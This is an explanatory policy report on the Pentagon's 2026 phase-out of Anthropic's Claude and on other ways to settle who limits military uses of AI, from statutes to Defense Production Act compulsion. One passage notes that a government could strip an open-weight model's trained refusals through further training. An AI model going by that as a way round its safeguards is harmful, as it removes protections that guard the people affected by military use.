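Semafor noted that when Hegseth signed the designation, an analyst predicted that removing Claude would be "painful" for the military. The removal took about seven months. In mid-June, Hegseth boasted that the department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever" three months earlier. The next day, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported. As much as a third may therefore still have been running on Anthropic's models.

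By 10 September the figure was about 90 per cent, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had switched "months ago". In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed that report and described the removal as about two months late. The dates suggest a shorter delay of roughly five weeks after the original deadline and less than a week after the revised deadline of 29 September.

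Some units may have kept Claude longer under the removal order's exemptions, but there appears to be no public count of how many the Pentagon granted.

Nobody has published a comparison of the military's work before and after the change, so the only evidence about lost capability is what officials say. Michael called the transition "great". He claimed Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations and written the case against Anthropic, so he was unlikely to say the replacements were worse. But his claim could well be true, because the Pentagon was comparing newer models with a version of Claude it was no longer updating.

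Another official told Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a personal subscription, as in four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email. The exclusion was probably not the main reason for the difference, since Claude would have had the same limits on GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon also depends less on any one supplier than it did in February. But it could have achieved that by signing the other companies while keeping Anthropic's Claude.

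### Other ways to settle the dispute

The exclusion replaced a supplier without settling who should limit military uses of AI. Other arrangements would give the decision to different people.

| Arrangement | Who would decide | What would enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute on military AI | Congress | Courts, inspectors and control of spending | Slow to pass, and secret uses are hard to challenge |
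| Negotiated limits with a planned handover | The Pentagon and the developer | Their contract | Depends on bargaining power |
| Certification for a stated use | An independent tester | Purchasing rules that require a certificate | Tests reliability, not whether a use is acceptable |
| Models the government owns or runs | The Pentagon | The Pentagon's own rules | Nobody outside can refuse |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | The president | Fines, prosecution and court orders | Depends on an unwilling developer |

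#### A statute

Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before building profiles of Americans from purchased data. It could also write the current rules on autonomous weapons into law, so that the Pentagon could not loosen them on its own. These limits would bind the government whichever company supplied the model, so Anthropic would not have to hold out alone while its competitors signed. Congress could also bar the Pentagon from spending money on a particular use of AI. Officials who defied that ban would violate a separate law, the Antideficiency Act, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.

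Getting Congress to act is difficult. The House passed a ban on many data purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty. In the act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to use more commercial technology, as TechNet pointed out to the D.C. Circuit. That makes disputes over commercial terms more likely without helping to resolve them. By late April, Axios was reporting that Congress had stalled on military AI. The defence authorisation act remains the most likely place for new limits, because Congress passes one almost every year.

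A statute would also be harder to enforce against surveillance than against weapons, because surveillance is easier to hide. And Congress might instead require every supplier to accept an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic would then have to comply or give up government work, and it could no longer object that Congress had not voted for Hegseth's demand.

#### Negotiated limits and a planned handover

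A contract could have kept the bans on the two uses, defined them properly, named an arbitrator for disputed cases and stopped Anthropic from adding restrictions partway through the term. If the Pentagon later found the limits intolerable, Anthropic would have had to keep the existing model running while a competitor took over. The parties came close to this arrangement, since Amodei had offered to help with a handover and they were still trading drafts on 4 March.

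A year would be safer for such a handover than the six months Hegseth allowed. The removal took the Pentagon about seven months even though he demanded speed, and some contractors expected to need at least six. The Pentagon would also need to test the replacement before an emergency, which means paying for a second supplier that it may never use much. That is expensive, but Michael wants several suppliers anyway.

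This arrangement would have addressed the Pentagon's reasonable fear that a supplier might leave it without technology it relied on, but not the objection that a company has no business setting limits on the military. It would also have protected the public only as long as the developer had something the Pentagon could not easily get elsewhere. By May the Pentagon had eight other companies to choose from, and Anthropic could no longer have obtained such terms.

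#### Independent testing

A tester could certify a model for a particular job, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular disease. A version of Claude might pass the test for translating intercepted radio messages but fail the one for choosing targets. CSIS's proposal to treat "kill chain" software as a weapon system would help, because the software would then have to pass the tests for weapons.

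Certification would add an outside evaluator to the Pentagon's existing tests and bar any use for which the model had not passed. It would also require evidence before a decision. TechNet pointed out that the Pentagon told the court, after designating Anthropic, that it was still assessing whether the company's models contained hidden technical exploits.

To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The trials must also resemble battlefield conditions, including an enemy trying to make the model fail. Each new Claude is a separately trained model, so testers would have to start again with every release, and the developer might be selling a better model before they finished.

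Certification could answer Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, which was that Claude could not yet do the job. If Claude passed a demanding independent test, he would need a different reason to keep objecting. Certification would not answer his objection to surveillance, because a model that identified every protester in a city without error would pass the test and be exactly what he feared. A certificate also does not control how a model is used afterwards. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for a disease its regulator never considered, and a commander could likewise use a model for a purpose its certifier never considered, unless the purchasing rules forbade it and somebody checked.

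#### Models the government owns or runs

The Pentagon could avoid these negotiations by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It could remove most trained refusals with further training, and no supplier could withdraw the model or see how officers used it. An open model's licence may still restrict its use. Meta's terms for its open Llama models, for instance, prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. But a developer that has handed over the weights has almost no means of enforcing such terms.

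Building a leading model from scratch would be a much bigger project. Anthropic's operating costs were more than $17 billion in the third quarter. That includes the cost of serving its customers, which the Pentagon would not have to match. But the department would have to hire from the same small group of researchers and keep paying for new versions. Adapting an open model for military work is more realistic, though the result may be less capable than the best closed models.

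This arrangement fully answers the objection about democratic authority, since officials would control the model throughout. It also removes the only outsider that refused in February. The remaining safeguards would be the Pentagon's own rules and whatever Congress and the courts could find out. A government that trusts those safeguards should be comfortable with this, but someone who doubts them should probably worry more about this option than about any contract the Pentagon has signed with OpenAI or Google.

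#### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders he finds them capable of filling, and to fill them before other customers' orders. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Act defines these terms broadly enough that they probably cover a language model. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

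Hegseth threatened to use the Act to get Claude without its usage restrictions. Only the contract barred the two prohibited uses of Claude Gov, so an order for the existing model on the government's terms would have removed the ban without any engineering. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act normally let a supplier reject an order from a buyer that will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that a usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the rules mean terms such as price and payment, or the Commerce Department could direct the company to accept the order anyway.

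Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify. The same rules normally let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude trained to choose human targets would be a new product. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a ventilator company. Making a developer train a model to do what it had deliberately trained the last one to refuse would go much further, and the developer could also argue that the government was compelling speech. No court seems to have decided the question. The Act can probably compel Anthropic to deliver the Claude it already has, perhaps without the usage policy, but probably not to train a new one.

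Even if the government won in court, it might not get a good model. A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, a trivial sum for Anthropic, though its executives could face up to a year in prison. The researchers who know how to train Claude could resign. If those who stayed did the work badly, the Pentagon would struggle to prove it was deliberate, since training sometimes produces disappointing models even when researchers do their best.

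According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus lists a more drastic possibility, nationalisation, among the company's political risks. If the government took over the company, it would not have to argue about terms of sale, but it would still need the researchers to stay.
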